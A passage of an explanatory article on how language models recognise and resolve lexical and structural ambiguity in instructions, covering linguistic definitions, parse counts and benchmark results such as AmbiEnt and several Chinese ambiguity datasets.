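# How language models handle lexical and structural ambiguity in instructions

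## What makes an instruction ambiguous?

An instruction is ambiguous when it has more than one reading, or complete meaning. Language models are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce text, and people direct them mostly by writing in ordinary language. People ask them to summarise a document or query a database and, if the model can operate other software, to move files, book rooms and send messages.

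The instruction "Delete the old logs and backups" is ambiguous. It can mean deleting only the old logs and old backups, or deleting the old logs and every backup, including last night's. English grammar allows both readings, so a model with access to the files has to decide how to respond. Linguists classified the main kinds of ambiguity long before language models existed, and experiments on models use the linguists' terms.

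### Words with several meanings

Lexical ambiguity arises when a word has more than one meaning. Linguists call this homonymy when the meanings are unrelated and polysemy when they are related. "Seal" is a homonym, so a designer told to "put a seal at the top of the page" could draw an official stamp or a sea animal. *Processing and Representation of Ambiguous Words in Chinese Reading* gives "paper" as an example of polysemy. It can mean writing material, an essay or a newspaper, so "cancel the paper order" could refer to printer supplies or a newspaper delivery. A word can also be both homonymous and polysemous. *Semantic ambiguity effects on traditional Chinese character naming* cites a dictionary with two unrelated entries for "bank", one financial and one for sloping ground, each with six related senses.

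Related meanings are probably more dangerous in an instruction than unrelated ones, because they tend to fit the same setting. An office, for example, receives both newspapers and printer paper. *Gamify4LexAmb*, a paper on written software requirements, gives the example "Develop a bank interface for checking account balances". The "interface" may be a screen for customers or a technical connection for other programs, and a developer who guesses wrong builds the wrong product. Number words can be ambiguous too. The linguist Thomas Wasow, in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated*, points out that "trillion" can mean either 10^12 or 10^18, so two readings of "report the debt in trillions" can differ by a factor of a million.

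The bank requirement is also ambiguous in a way that a dictionary entry for "interface" wouldn't reveal, because its words can be grouped differently. The software might be for checking the balances of accounts or for the balances of checking accounts.

### Words that group in several ways

A sentence is structurally ambiguous when a reader can group its words, or order their scope, in more than one way. One kind is attachment ambiguity, where it is unclear which part of the sentence a phrase modifies. In "move the files with the script", "with the script" may modify "move", so that the script is the tool, or "the files", so that it specifies which files to move.

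The instruction about logs and backups is ambiguous because its adjective comes before two joined nouns. Wasow's example is "small men and women", where the women may or may not be small. Saparina and Lapata (2024) classify this pattern as attachment ambiguity too in *AMBROSIA*, a set of ambiguous questions to databases, because it is again unclear what a modifier applies to.

Scope ambiguity concerns how much of a sentence a word such as "every", "a" or "not" applies to. "Assign a reviewer to every document" may mean that one reviewer handles all the documents, or that each document gets a reviewer, possibly a different one each time. Saparina and Lapata use the example "What activities does each gym offer?", which can be a request for a separate list per gym or for the activities that all the gyms share. They classify scope ambiguity as structural. Wasow is less sure, because he knows of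 no compelling argument that the readings of such sentences have different phrase structures.

Saparina and Lapata define a question as ambiguous if at least two database queries fit it and return different results. This definition is also useful for instructions because it makes ambiguity depend on the situation. If every backup on the machine is old, "delete the old logs and backups" still has two readings, but both remove the same files.

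### Vagueness and underspecification

In everyday speech, "ambiguous" covers more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions films with ambiguous endings, and "Jane's sister will come to visit" when Jane has several sisters. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) quotes the computational linguist Poesio, who called ambiguity "one of the most difficult to define" among the important aspects of language. Most of the confusion comes from two related concepts, which small changes to the logs example illustrate.

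"Delete the large logs" is vague because "large" has one meaning here but no clear size at which a log becomes large. "Schedule the logs for deletion" is underspecified because its meaning is clear enough but the date is missing. Wasow pictures the meanings of expressions as regions in a space, where an ambiguous expression picks out more than one region and a vague expression picks out one region with fuzzy edges. An ambiguous instruction needs a choice between readings, a vague one needs a threshold, and an underspecified one needs the missing fact.

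One sentence can have several of these problems at once. "Old" is vague, so even after the user explains that only the old backups should be deleted, the model still has to decide whether a backup from March is old. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, make the same observation about "harmful". It may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and each of those has unclear boundaries.

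Ambiguity and underspecification lead to different failures. *LHAW* (2026), which covers long tasks for AI agents (models that carry out work in many steps), describes an instruction as semantically ambiguous when each valid reading leads to a different but potentially complete answer. It calls a task underspecified when it can't be solved because critical information is missing. An agent that lacks a password has to stop, so somebody finds out, but an agent that picks the wrong reading can finish the task and appear to have succeeded.

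A missing detail is not always a fault. In *Position*, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) distinguish users who have a definite outcome in mind from those who delegate ("handle the deployment"), those who don't care ("use any reasonable color scheme"), and those who discover what they want only once they see a result. A user with a definite outcome in mind may badly need the model to ask about the missing detail, but asking a user who doesn't care wastes time.

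Many benchmarks, the test sets researchers use to compare models, mix ambiguity with vagueness and underspecification. Saparina and Lapata include vague questions alongside scope and attachment, and say in a footnote that they call vagueness a type of ambiguity "for simplicity". *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026), on agents that act in a physical scene, counts "the large chair" as ambiguous, and also "the cup" in a room with several cups. But "cup" has the same meaning for each cup, and the instruction just doesn't specify which one. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) has five kinds of "ambiguity" and puts both lexical and structural ambiguity in one of them. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) instead lists lexical ambiguity as a type of underspecification. In AmbiEnt, the dataset from *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023),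 lexical, syntactic and scope cases make up only about 36 percent of the ambiguous examples, by the paper's own estimates. A score for "handling ambiguity" can therefore largely measure something else, such as whether a model notices that a date is missing.

### How fast readings multiply

Ordinary sentences often have far more than two readings, in large part because a phrase can attach to different parts of the sentence. The instruction "copy the files in the folder with the script" has two prepositional phrases after the object, and grammar permits five parses, or ways of grouping the words.

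| "in the folder" belongs to | "with the script" belongs to | What the instruction asks for |
|---|---|---|
| copy | copy | Work in the folder, and use the script to copy the files |
| copy | folder | Work in the folder that holds the script, and copy the files |
| files | copy | Take the files that are in the folder, and use the script to copy them |
| files | files | Copy those files that are in the folder and come with the script |
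| files | folder | Copy the files that are in the folder that holds the script |

A sixth combination would attach "in the folder" to "copy" and "with the script" to "files", but grammar rules it out because the two links would cross.

Church and Patil (1982) showed in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* that these parse counts follow the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Counting from zero, the nth Catalan number is Cat(n) = (2n)! / (n! × (n+1)!). A sentence with n prepositional phrases after the object of a verb like "see" or "copy" has Cat(n+1) parses, which means 2 for one phrase, 5 for two, 14 for three and 42 for four.

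The table shows why. Cut the row of phrases at some point, so that the first i of them build up the object ("the files in the folder") and the remaining n − i fall outside it. The phrases inside the object can group among themselves in Cat(i) ways and those outside it in Cat(n−i) ways. Multiply the two, then add up the products for every possible cut:

Cat(n+1) = Cat(0)×Cat(n) + Cat(1)×Cat(n−1) + … + Cat(n)×Cat(0)

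With two phrases, the number of parses is 1×2 + 1×1 + 2×1 = 5. An instruction with "put" needs one more phrase to reach the same number, because one phrase has to say where the thing goes. "Put the block in the box on the table" has two parses, and adding a third phrase, "in the kitchen", gives it five.

Church and Patil checked the series against a working parser, a program that finds the grammatical structures of a sentence. On strings such as "It was the number of products of products" the program returned exactly the Catalan number of parses, up to 4,862 for nine phrases. They credited V. Pratt with pointing out the mathematics to them and suspected that specialists in formal languages already knew it. Lexical ambiguity adds more parses. In one of their examples "total" may be a noun or a verb, and one reading allows five parses and the other two, for seven in all.

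Wasow cites a real instruction from the same period, "List sales of the products produced in 1973 with the products produced in 1972", for which a parser found 455 parses. Scope ambiguity can produce even more analyses. Liu and colleagues mention a collection of analysed sentences in which 5 percent have at least 650,000 analyses each when every ordering of the quantifiers is counted.

These figures overstate the practical problem, since a parse is only a grouping that grammar permits. Many parses make no sense, such as the reading of "I saw the man with the bucket" in which the speaker uses the bucket to see. Others have nearly the same meaning. "They built the house on the hillside" describes the same house whether "on the hillside" attaches to "built" or to "the house". Only the handful of parses that are plausible and lead to different actions matter for an instruction, and no formula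 gives their number.

### Why people rarely notice

Hardly anyone who reads the instruction about 1973 notices more than one of the 455 possibilities. Context and common sense rule out most of them before the reader is aware of them. Wasow observes that people do notice ambiguities in headlines and signs ("Doctor Testifies in Horse Suit"), which are short texts with little context around them.

People also overlook ambiguities that context does not remove. Wasow describes experiments by Victor Ferreira and colleagues in which one participant had to identify a picture for another. When the display held both a flying bat and a baseball bat, speakers added a word to tell them apart only about 60 percent of the time. When it held two flying bats of different sizes, they added "big" or "small" 99 percent of the time. Speakers often missed the double meaning of their own word. Wasow also gave more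 than a hundred students in a course on language a riddle about a boat full of people with "not a single person" aboard. Only one student worked out that everyone on the boat was married.

Writers don't seem to do much better with structure. Wasow examined about 1,200 verb phrases from a corpus of published prose to see whether writers reorder words to avoid ambiguous attachments. Ambiguity alone had no significant effect on word order, although it had some effect in combination with phrase length. If writers do so little to avoid ambiguity in edited prose, they are unlikely to do more in hurried prompts to a chatbot.

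*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that when one person tells another what to build out of blocks, the builder rarely asks directly about a linguistic ambiguity. Some of these ambiguities come up again later in the conversation, when the builder needs confirmation after all. A user who doesn't see that an instruction to a language model has two readings can't be expected to say which one is right.

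### Why languages stay ambiguous

Although ambiguity causes misunderstandings, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that any efficient system of communication will look ambiguous, provided that context gives some information about meaning.

Their argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H[M] is a listener's uncertainty about the meaning before considering context, and H[M|C] is the average uncertainty left once the context is known. If context is informative, then H[M] > H[M|C]. For example, a word with two equally likely meanings has one bit of uncertainty. If each context makes one of the meanings 95 percent likely, about 0.29 bits remain. An efficient speaker supplies only those 0.29 bits, because the rest would repeat what the listener can already infer. But 0.29 bits cannot resolve a whole bit of uncertainty,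 so the words will be ambiguous to anyone who sees them without their context.

A companion argument is that ambiguity saves effort. Short, common words are easy to say and process, so when two meanings rarely turn up in the same context, using the easier word for both saves work. Piantadosi and colleagues tested the prediction that easier words have more meanings. In English, German and Dutch, shorter and more frequent words did have more meanings. Words whose sound sequences were more typical of the language also had more meanings in German and Dutch, but not in English.

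The evidence is about words and syllables, and is of little help in explaining attachment ambiguity. Wasow asks why English doesn't put prepositional phrases before the object, which would remove a vast amount of attachment ambiguity with no obvious drawback. Piantadosi and colleagues grant that their argument does not make every kind of ambiguity efficient. They also conclude that they have answered Noam Chomsky's claim that language is not designed for communication. The linguist Peter Svenonius rejects this conclusion in *Language is only used for communication*, because he thinks they misunderstood the claim. The inequality between the two entropies holds regardless of who is right about the purpose of language.

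The argument that ambiguity makes language efficient assumes that speaker and listener share nearly the same code and ability to use context, and that working out the meaning takes little effort. These assumptions matter more for instructions to a model. Two colleagues who set up a server together meet them when one asks the other to delete the old logs and backups. A model given the same request may know nothing beyond the prompt and the files it can open, so it may lack the context that the short wording relies on. Wagner and colleagues apply the efficiency argument to software and conclude that ordinary language is better when many outcomes would be acceptable. When the user needs one exact result, they argue, describing it in prose eventually takes more effort than writing it in a formal language. For example, a command that names each file to delete is tedious to type but has only one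 reading.

### What a model can do about it

A model that receives "delete the old logs and backups" can respond in four ways. It can act on one reading without telling the user that others exist, which is called silent resolution. It can act and state the reading it assumed ("I took 'old' to cover the backups too"). It can list the readings. Or it can ask a clarifying question, whose answer would settle which reading the user meant, such as "All the backups, or only the old ones?" The reading a model adopts when nothing in the prompt favours either one is its default reading.

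It is not always a mistake for a model to silently choose one meaning of an ambiguous instruction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry about models that decide for the user what contested terms such as "hate speech" mean, but they concede that a model must often pick a single meaning to be useful. Wasow says that clarifying questions interrupt and delay human conversation, but that people ask them anyway because a misunderstanding is worse.

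A model's options for handling ambiguity also work differently for questions and for actions. If a user asks what activities each gym offers, the model can answer under both readings. It cannot both keep and delete last night's backup, so listing the possible readings of a deletion request is close to asking which one the user meant, and stating the assumed reading after acting may come too late.

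Handling an ambiguous instruction well takes three abilities, which experiments measure separately. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on clarification in software tasks, describes the usual division as detection and clarification. A finer division is helpful for language models.

A model recognises ambiguity when it can tell that a sentence has more than one reading. A typical test gives the model a sentence and a possible reading, and asks whether the sentence could mean that. Producing the readings is harder because the model has to come up with them itself. Researchers may ask for disambiguations, which are rewrites that each keep only one reading, or for a database query per reading, as Saparina and Lapata do. The strict measure is full coverage, the share of ambiguous requests for which a model produces every valid reading. To test whether a model acts on the ambiguity it recognises, researchers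 give it an ambiguous request without hinting that anything is unusual, and check whether it asks a question, states an assumption or just proceeds.

One of these results can't stand in for another, as studies of people show. Liu and colleagues' annotators overwhelmingly accepted all the valid readings of a sentence when they saw them written out, but Wasow's students, who weren't shown the readings, missed the second meaning of "single". A model could likewise explain both readings of the logs instruction when asked about them, yet still delete last night's backup when given the instruction during ordinary work.

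## Can models recognise that a sentence has more than one reading?

Testing whether a model recognises ambiguity requires sentences that are known to be ambiguous. Listing every reading is impractical for a sentence with hundreds of parses and requires a formal notation for meanings. Liu and colleagues avoided both problems in AmbiEnt by looking only at what can be inferred from each sentence.

### Ambiguity as a change in what follows

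AmbiEnt contains 1,645 pairs of English sentences, each consisting of a premise followed by a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be), contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). Most datasets of this kind allow one label per pair. Liu and colleagues allowed several, and they count a pair as ambiguous when different readings lead to different labels. By this definition, 35.2 percent of the pairs are ambiguous, and each of those comes with a disambiguation for every label.

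One example pairs the premise "The novel has been banned in many schools because of its explicit language" with the hypothesis "The novel has not been banned in many schools". The hypothesis has a scope ambiguity, because "not" may or may not apply to "many". It can mean that many schools have not banned the novel, which could be true or false given the premise, so the label is neutral. It can also mean that not many schools have banned it, which contradicts the premise. When nine paid online workers labelled the original pair, four chose neutral and five chose contradiction. When the hypothesis was replaced with an unambiguous version of either reading, all nine agreed on the label.

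AmbiEnt's definition of ambiguity, like Saparina and Lapata's for database questions, ignores double meanings that make no difference. But the sentences in AmbiEnt are mostly statements, and nobody has to act on them.

The authors wrote or collected 142 of the pairs. For the rest, they had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, imitate pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Linguistics students then labelled 2,616 of the results, and 1,503 passed the students' and authors' checks. The authors dropped pairs that depended only on vagueness, such as whether a six-foot man is "tall". They kept many pragmatic cases, which depend on what the speaker is using the sentence to do. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news. Pragmatic cases make up an estimated 45 percent of the ambiguous pairs.

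### Writing, judging and continuing a reading

Liu and colleagues ran three tests on the ambiguous pairs in 2023. GPT-4 was the newest of the six models they tested, so the scores are out of date.

In the hardest test, the model had to write the disambiguations itself. The prompt explained that an ambiguity made the hypothesis difficult to judge and gave four solved examples. Three workers then reviewed each answer for a sample of 50 pairs. An answer counted as correct only if the majority accepted every rewrite as a possible reading and chose the same labels as the model. GPT-4 succeeded on 16 of the 50 pairs (32 percent), ChatGPT on 18 percent, and the other four models on 10 percent or less. Because the sample was small, GPT-4's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 46 percent.

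Some of the successes were doubtful as well. One premise was "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", which can mean either that his mother advises him to follow his dreams or that he ignores her advice in order to follow them. ChatGPT repeated the sentence and added that he therefore does, or therefore does not, follow his dreams. Each addition forces one reading, so the answer is technically right, but it doesn't explain what makes the sentence ambiguous. The prompt also included the hint that there was an ambiguity to find, which users don't give with ordinary instructions.

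In the second test, the model saw an ambiguous sentence and one of its valid readings and, instead of writing, marked statements about them as true or false. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4 and for LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta.

| Statement about a valid reading | Correct answer | GPT-4 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This may mean" | True | 91.6 | 96.1 |
| "This does not necessarily mean" | True | 68.8 | 92.1 |
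| "This cannot mean" | False | 81.8 | 11.8 |
| "This can only mean" | False | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| Average | | 63.0 | 55.0 |

GPT-4 had the highest average accuracy of the six models, at 63 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. But it got all four statements right for only 2.5 percent of the readings, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. It also contradicted itself on 76 percent of the pairs of readings of the same sentence, answering that the sentence may have either meaning, but also that it can only have the first and that it can only have the second. A model would contradict itself in the same way if it answered that "delete the old logs and backups" can only refer to old backups and also that it can only refer to all backups.

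GPT-4's mediocre average combines a score of 81 percent across the first three statements with almost complete failure on the fourth. "Can only mean" and "does not necessarily mean" are opposites, yet GPT-4 must have accepted both for at least 58 percent of the readings, given the percentages. It may have lost track of the second reading while judging the first, or it may have taken "can only mean" loosely, as a question about whether the rewrite was a good paraphrase. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. A habit of agreeing accounts for LLaMA's answers, which were "true" at least 80 percent of the time for every kind of statement, but not for GPT-4's, since GPT-4 rejected most of the "cannot mean" statements.

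The third test involves no questions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. If it has learned that a sentence has two readings, continuations that suit either one should be reasonably likely after that sentence. Liu and colleagues had each model write 100 one-sentence continuations, c, of each disambiguation, d. They then measured how much less likely those continuations were after the ambiguous sentence, a. The average loss is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

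D(P(·|d) ‖ P(·|a)) ≈ (1/100) × Σ log [P(c|d) / P(c|a)]

In an invented example, two readings have no continuations in common and the model gives each reading half of the probability. Each continuation is then half as likely after the ambiguous sentence as after the disambiguation that allows it, so the divergence is 1 bit for both readings. If the model instead gives one reading 95 percent of the probability, the divergence is about 0.07 bits for that reading and 4.3 bits for the other.

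As a baseline for divergence, Liu and colleagues made a distractor by swapping a noun in the ambiguous sentence, such as "library" for "school". A model passes if the distractor has a larger divergence than every valid reading. FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, passed for 81.0 percent of the sentences, compared with 32.8 percent by chance, although it had written no correct disambiguations in the first test. Liu and colleagues could not test GPT-4 or ChatGPT because OpenAI's interface did not provide the necessary probabilities.

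The pass mark is low, however. In the invented case, a model that gives a reading only 5 percent probability still passes if the distractor's divergence is above 4.3 bits, as it may well be for a sentence about the wrong building. Liu and colleagues warn that the swapped noun can make the test too easy. They also found that the test can underrate a model, because disambiguations tend to sound stiff and so do the continuations based on them. These continuations then look unlikely after a casually worded sentence, even when the meaning fits.

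### The comparison with people

Liu and colleagues compare GPT-4's 32 percent with 89.7 percent for people, but the human workers did not write any readings themselves. They saw the linguists' disambiguations mixed with a distractor, marked the ones that were possible readings, and labelled the resulting pairs. The 89.7 percent is the share of examples for which a majority of nine workers accepted all the linguists' readings and confirmed their labels.

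It is reasonable to use this figure to compare GPT-4's rewrites with the linguists', because workers judged both in much the same way. But the linguists had advantages. Two of them worked on each generated pair, they could discard a bad one, and the authors added readings that both had missed, while GPT-4 had to answer every item it was given. The figure does not support a comparison between GPT-4 and ordinary people, because nobody measured how many readings the workers would have found on their own, which, judging by Wasow's riddle, would have been far fewer.

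The "this may mean" statements allow a closer comparison between workers and GPT-4. Workers accepted 96.7 percent of the valid readings and GPT-4 accepted 91.6 percent, a small gap. But GPT-4 never had to reject a false reading, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100 percent. Workers also saw distractors, which were meant to be false readings, and accepted 46.7 percent of them. Some of these acceptances were correct, because the distractors were made by translating sentences into Yorùbá and back, which sometimes produced a faithful paraphrase.

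The workers' first task is the closest to interpreting an instruction. They saw the ambiguous pair without its possible readings and had to choose one label. Their agreement was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. It rose to 0.67 when disambiguated sentences replaced the ambiguous ones. So different workers had apparently settled on different readings, and the first task gave them no way to report another reading.

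### Asking outright whether a sentence is ambiguous

Most later studies ask the model directly whether a sentence has more than one reading. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) examined whether models recognise ambiguity in general or only in famous examples. They collected 40 examples, of which 8 were syntactically ambiguous, 16 were lexically ambiguous, and 16 were pairs that sound alike. A few of the lexical examples are instructions, such as "Give me a ring" and "Show me the light feathers". They then changed single words or the word order to produce AmbAdv, a set of 1,529 sentences, 671 of them ambiguous.

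Their best-known starting sentence is "The man saw the woman with the telescope". It stays ambiguous when "binoculars" replaces "telescope", but they label it unambiguous when the replacement is "book" or the rhyming "gyroscope". Grammar still permits both parses, but people don't look at each other through books, and they prompted the models to take such knowledge of the world into account.

The four models were small and open, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) each. The table shows their percentage accuracy on two parts of AmbAdv and on the premises from AmbiEnt, averaged over eight wordings of the question. The last row is an estimate of the score for always answering "no".

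| Model | Syntactic | Lexical | AmbiEnt premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 44 | 49 | 69 |
| Mistral 0.3 | 36 | 41 | 70 |
| Llama 3 | 46 | 36 | 64 |
| Gemma | 53 | 27 | 30 |
| Always "no" (estimate) | about 50 | about 73 | about 74 |

Karamolegkou and colleagues observe that most models do worse on AmbAdv than on AmbiEnt, although AmbAdv's sentences are simpler. This may only reflect AmbiEnt's larger share of unambiguous sentences (see the last row). Only about 26 percent of AmbiEnt's premises are ambiguous (35.2 percent of the pairs are ambiguous, and the ambiguity is in the premise in 74.3 percent of those), so always answering "no" would beat every model on that set. Gemma said "yes" to almost everything, so its accuracy is close to the share of ambiguous sentences in each set and can be used to estimate the lexical entry in the last row. The paper reports a "yes bias" in most of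 the models, but Gemma's is by far the clearest.

The same bias turned up in Chinese. In *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 900 ambiguous sentences from everyday situations, with disambiguations, and sorted the sentences into nine kinds of lexical, syntactic and pragmatic ambiguity. Their motivation is practical, since a shopping agent told to "return the phone and computer accessories I purchased last month" might send back a phone that the customer meant to keep.

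Researchers tested eight open models and scored them with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to the ambiguous and unambiguous classes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores badly. DeepSeek-R1, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, scored 62.6, and none of the others scored above 55. Models built to reason before answering often called clear sentences ambiguous. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether a sentence was ambiguous, the probability of a "yes" did not consistently fall after they replaced an ambiguous sentence with a disambiguated version.

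Yet Wu and colleagues also found that models tended to commit confidently to a single reading when the prompt didn't mention ambiguity. A "yes" to the direct question is therefore poor evidence that a model would have noticed the ambiguity by itself. A tool that checked every instruction with this question would also raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a small trained classifier to look for ambiguity in 200 political claims. It caught 88.8 percent of the claims in which fact-checkers had noted an ambiguity, but about seven in eight of its alarms were for claims where they had noted none. Many of those alarms pointed to real ambiguities that the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned.

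*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, with 5,712 short Chinese sentences and phrases, 2,414 of them ambiguous, from 18 grammatical patterns. One pattern puts two verbs before a noun, so the same words can mean "evaluate and improve the workflow" or "evaluate the improved workflow". Twelve models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families mostly did about as well as guessing, and larger or newer models were not reliably better. In a second task, the models were given an ambiguous and an unambiguous sentence and had to pick the one more likely to be ambiguous. A bias toward answering "yes" can't affect that choice, but accuracy was still only 51 to 56 percent, so that bias doesn't fully explain the poor results. Some models had a different bias in this task and kept choosing the first sentence.

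Mo and colleagues think that one-word answers understate what the models can do. When they let models reason step by step, the answers became more balanced and usually more accurate in the comparison task. Wu and colleagues found the reverse for several models. Step-by-step prompting lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 62.6 to 55.2 and lowered the scores of two mid-sized Qwen3 models by more than 10 points each. This may be because longer reasoning gives a model more chances to produce a far-fetched reading, a habit Wu and colleagues call overthinking.

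Labelled examples helped much more. When Wu and colleagues retrieved similar sentences with their correct answers and added them to the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 rose to 87.0. A far smaller model of the older BERT type, trained specifically for the task, reached 91.8. That score probably overstates the smaller model's ability to recognise ambiguity. Disambiguations tend to be longer than the sentences they replace (by 2.36 words on average in AmbiEnt), and the researchers gave this model the length of each sentence as an input, so it may have learned partly to identify rewritten sentences.

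### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also correctly say that a sentence is ambiguous but give the wrong reason. Mo and colleagues read the reasoning that Qwen3-32B produced and found three common faults. In one, the model missed the second reading altogether. For example, it concluded that a Chinese phrase meaning either "the gardener who tends the garden" or "take care of the garden's gardener" had only one reading. In another, it misidentified the source of the ambiguity, such as when it called a sentence about "scientific evidence" ambiguous because people may understand that concept differently. It also did this when its final answer was correct, so accuracy can overstate how often a model has identified the ambiguity.

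The third fault matters most for instructions. Given a phrase that can mean "all damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", the model listed both readings but answered that the phrase was not ambiguous, on the grounds that the first was more usual in Chinese. In an instruction about which machines to scrap, the user might mean the less likely reading.

Asking models to state the readings exposes such faults. Karamolegkou and colleagues had their four models disambiguate 120 syntactically ambiguous sentences. Only Qwen and Llama produced accurate rewrites, and only for the original sentences and those with synonyms. Qwen called "The man saw the woman with the book" ambiguous and offered a second reading in which the woman had written a book. Sometimes a model gave readings about a telescope for a sentence that contained a different instrument, which the researchers take as a sign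 of memorised examples.

Wu and colleagues asked models for all the meanings of each sentence. DeepSeek-R1 did best, finding 39.7 percent of the readings the annotators had listed. Telling it that the sentence was ambiguous raised this only to 40.3 percent. No model, whatever its size, produced the exact set of readings for any sentence, which suggests that the criterion was very strict. Other language models matched the answers to the annotators' readings because human scoring would have cost too much. Saparina and Lapata's AMBROSIA uses database questions, which allow a more mechanical check.

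A model that misidentifies the ambiguity is also likely to ask the wrong clarifying question. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, the grammar left it unclear who had cried. The model detected an ambiguity but asked why the person had cried, and no answer to that question would have shown who it was.

### Information that the answer does not use

A model may register an ambiguity internally even if it answers questions about it poorly. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes for each word at each layer. They used 142 variants of the telescope sentence and two of the models, Llama 3 and Gemma. At the sixth layer, a probe on the sentence's last noun separated ambiguous from unambiguous variants with 83 percent accuracy in Llama 3 and 93 percent in Gemma, and accuracy rose in later layers. At the final position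 in the prompt, from which the model generates its answer, probes reached 85 to 90 percent from about the twelfth layer on. Yet the models' actual answers about syntactic ambiguity were close to chance.

The researchers conclude that the information is present but the models do not use it. A less interesting explanation is also possible because the test material is narrow. In many of the variants, the label depends on whether the last noun is something to look through, so a probe on that noun might have learned to tell optical instruments from other objects rather than to detect two readings. The distinction did not appear in the first layer, where the model has not yet combined the words. This is some evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because early layers may also work out what sort of object a word names. Testing the same probe on "move the files with the script"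 would be more informative.

Translation gives further indirect evidence, since a translator often has to pick one reading. Mo and colleagues sampled 50 English translations of each Chinese sentence from 11 Qwen models and measured how widely their meanings varied. For every model, translations of ambiguous sentences varied more than those of unambiguous ones, although the difference was small for models trained to follow instructions. One Chinese phrase can mean either "protect the owner's cat" or "a cat that protects its owner". The instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 translated it as the description of a cat in all 50 samples, and the 14-billion-parameter version translated it as the order in all 50, so neither model's translations showed that the phrase had a second reading.

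### Results from 2026

Nobody appears to have published results from rerunning AmbiEnt's three original tests on the leading models of 2026, so GPT-4's 2023 scores can't show what current models can do.

The nearest result is in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026), which tested smaller commercial models such as GPT-5.4-mini on 150 AmbiEnt pairs, half of them ambiguous. A model picks out phrases that might be ambiguous and, in a separate prompt, writes three clarifications of each. A model then labels the pair under every combination of clarifications. The method scores a pair as more ambiguous the more its labels depend on the clarifications, instead of asking a model for a verdict. In the entropy notation used earlier, the score is H[Y] − H[Y|C], where Y is the label and C is the clarification.

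Using GPT-5.4-mini, the method scored a randomly chosen ambiguous pair higher than a randomly chosen unambiguous one 78 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. With two Gemini Flash models, the figures were 76 and 72 percent. A baseline that used GPT-5.4-mini's stated confidence reached 51 percent. The method's F1 score was 73.8 at the most favourable cut-off, but calling every pair ambiguous would give 66.7 on a balanced set. Lee and colleagues also gave the models worked examples of what to look for, so the results reflect a purpose-built procedure more than what the models would notice unprompted.

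Other studies with recent models are less directly about lexical and structural ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, but covers factual questions. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports high scores for finding ambiguities planted in business tasks, 0.956 out of 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.922 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The prompts listed the types of ambiguity and required exactly three answers per task, so the models didn't have to work out whether anything was ambiguous. Many of the planted problems were missing facts or conflicting definitions. The models differed most on imprecise wording, the category closest to lexical and structural ambiguity. Gemini raised no false alarms there, GPT-5.1 missed some cases, and DeepSeek 3.2 struggled to find them.

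## Which meaning of an ambiguous word do models choose?

A model that misses one meaning of a word still has to use another. Usually the choice is easy, because the rest of the sentence fits only one meaning. In "the bank charged me a fee", for example, "bank" means a financial institution. The choice is harder in an instruction such as "cancel the paper order", where "paper" could equally well mean newspapers or printer paper.

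### How context settles a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. "Bank" starts with essentially the same numbers in every sentence. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other words, so "bank" soon has different numbers after "fishing" than after "fee". After the last layer, the model turns the numbers into a probability for every possible next word.

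The models behind chatbots represent each word using only that word and the words before it. In "I went to the bank for fishing", the representation of "bank" can't reflect "fishing", so the model has to resolve the meaning later, in its representations of "fishing" and the words that follow. This makes little difference to how a model answers an instruction, because it processes the whole instruction before it writes anything, but it does matter for experiments that measure the representation of the ambiguous word itself.

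Models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word well when the context is clear. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh, 2025) cites work by Lorenzo Proietti and colleagues, who used the internal representations of older models such as BERT to tell unrelated meanings apart with 95 percent accuracy.

### Similar representations, different predictions

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) followed ambiguous words through the layers of three models: GPT-2 Small (2019, 117 million parameters), Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion) and Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion). Newer versions have since replaced Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that used the same word with two different meanings, starting from drafts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some words had unrelated meanings,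 and others, such as "mouse", had a newer meaning that grew out of an older one.

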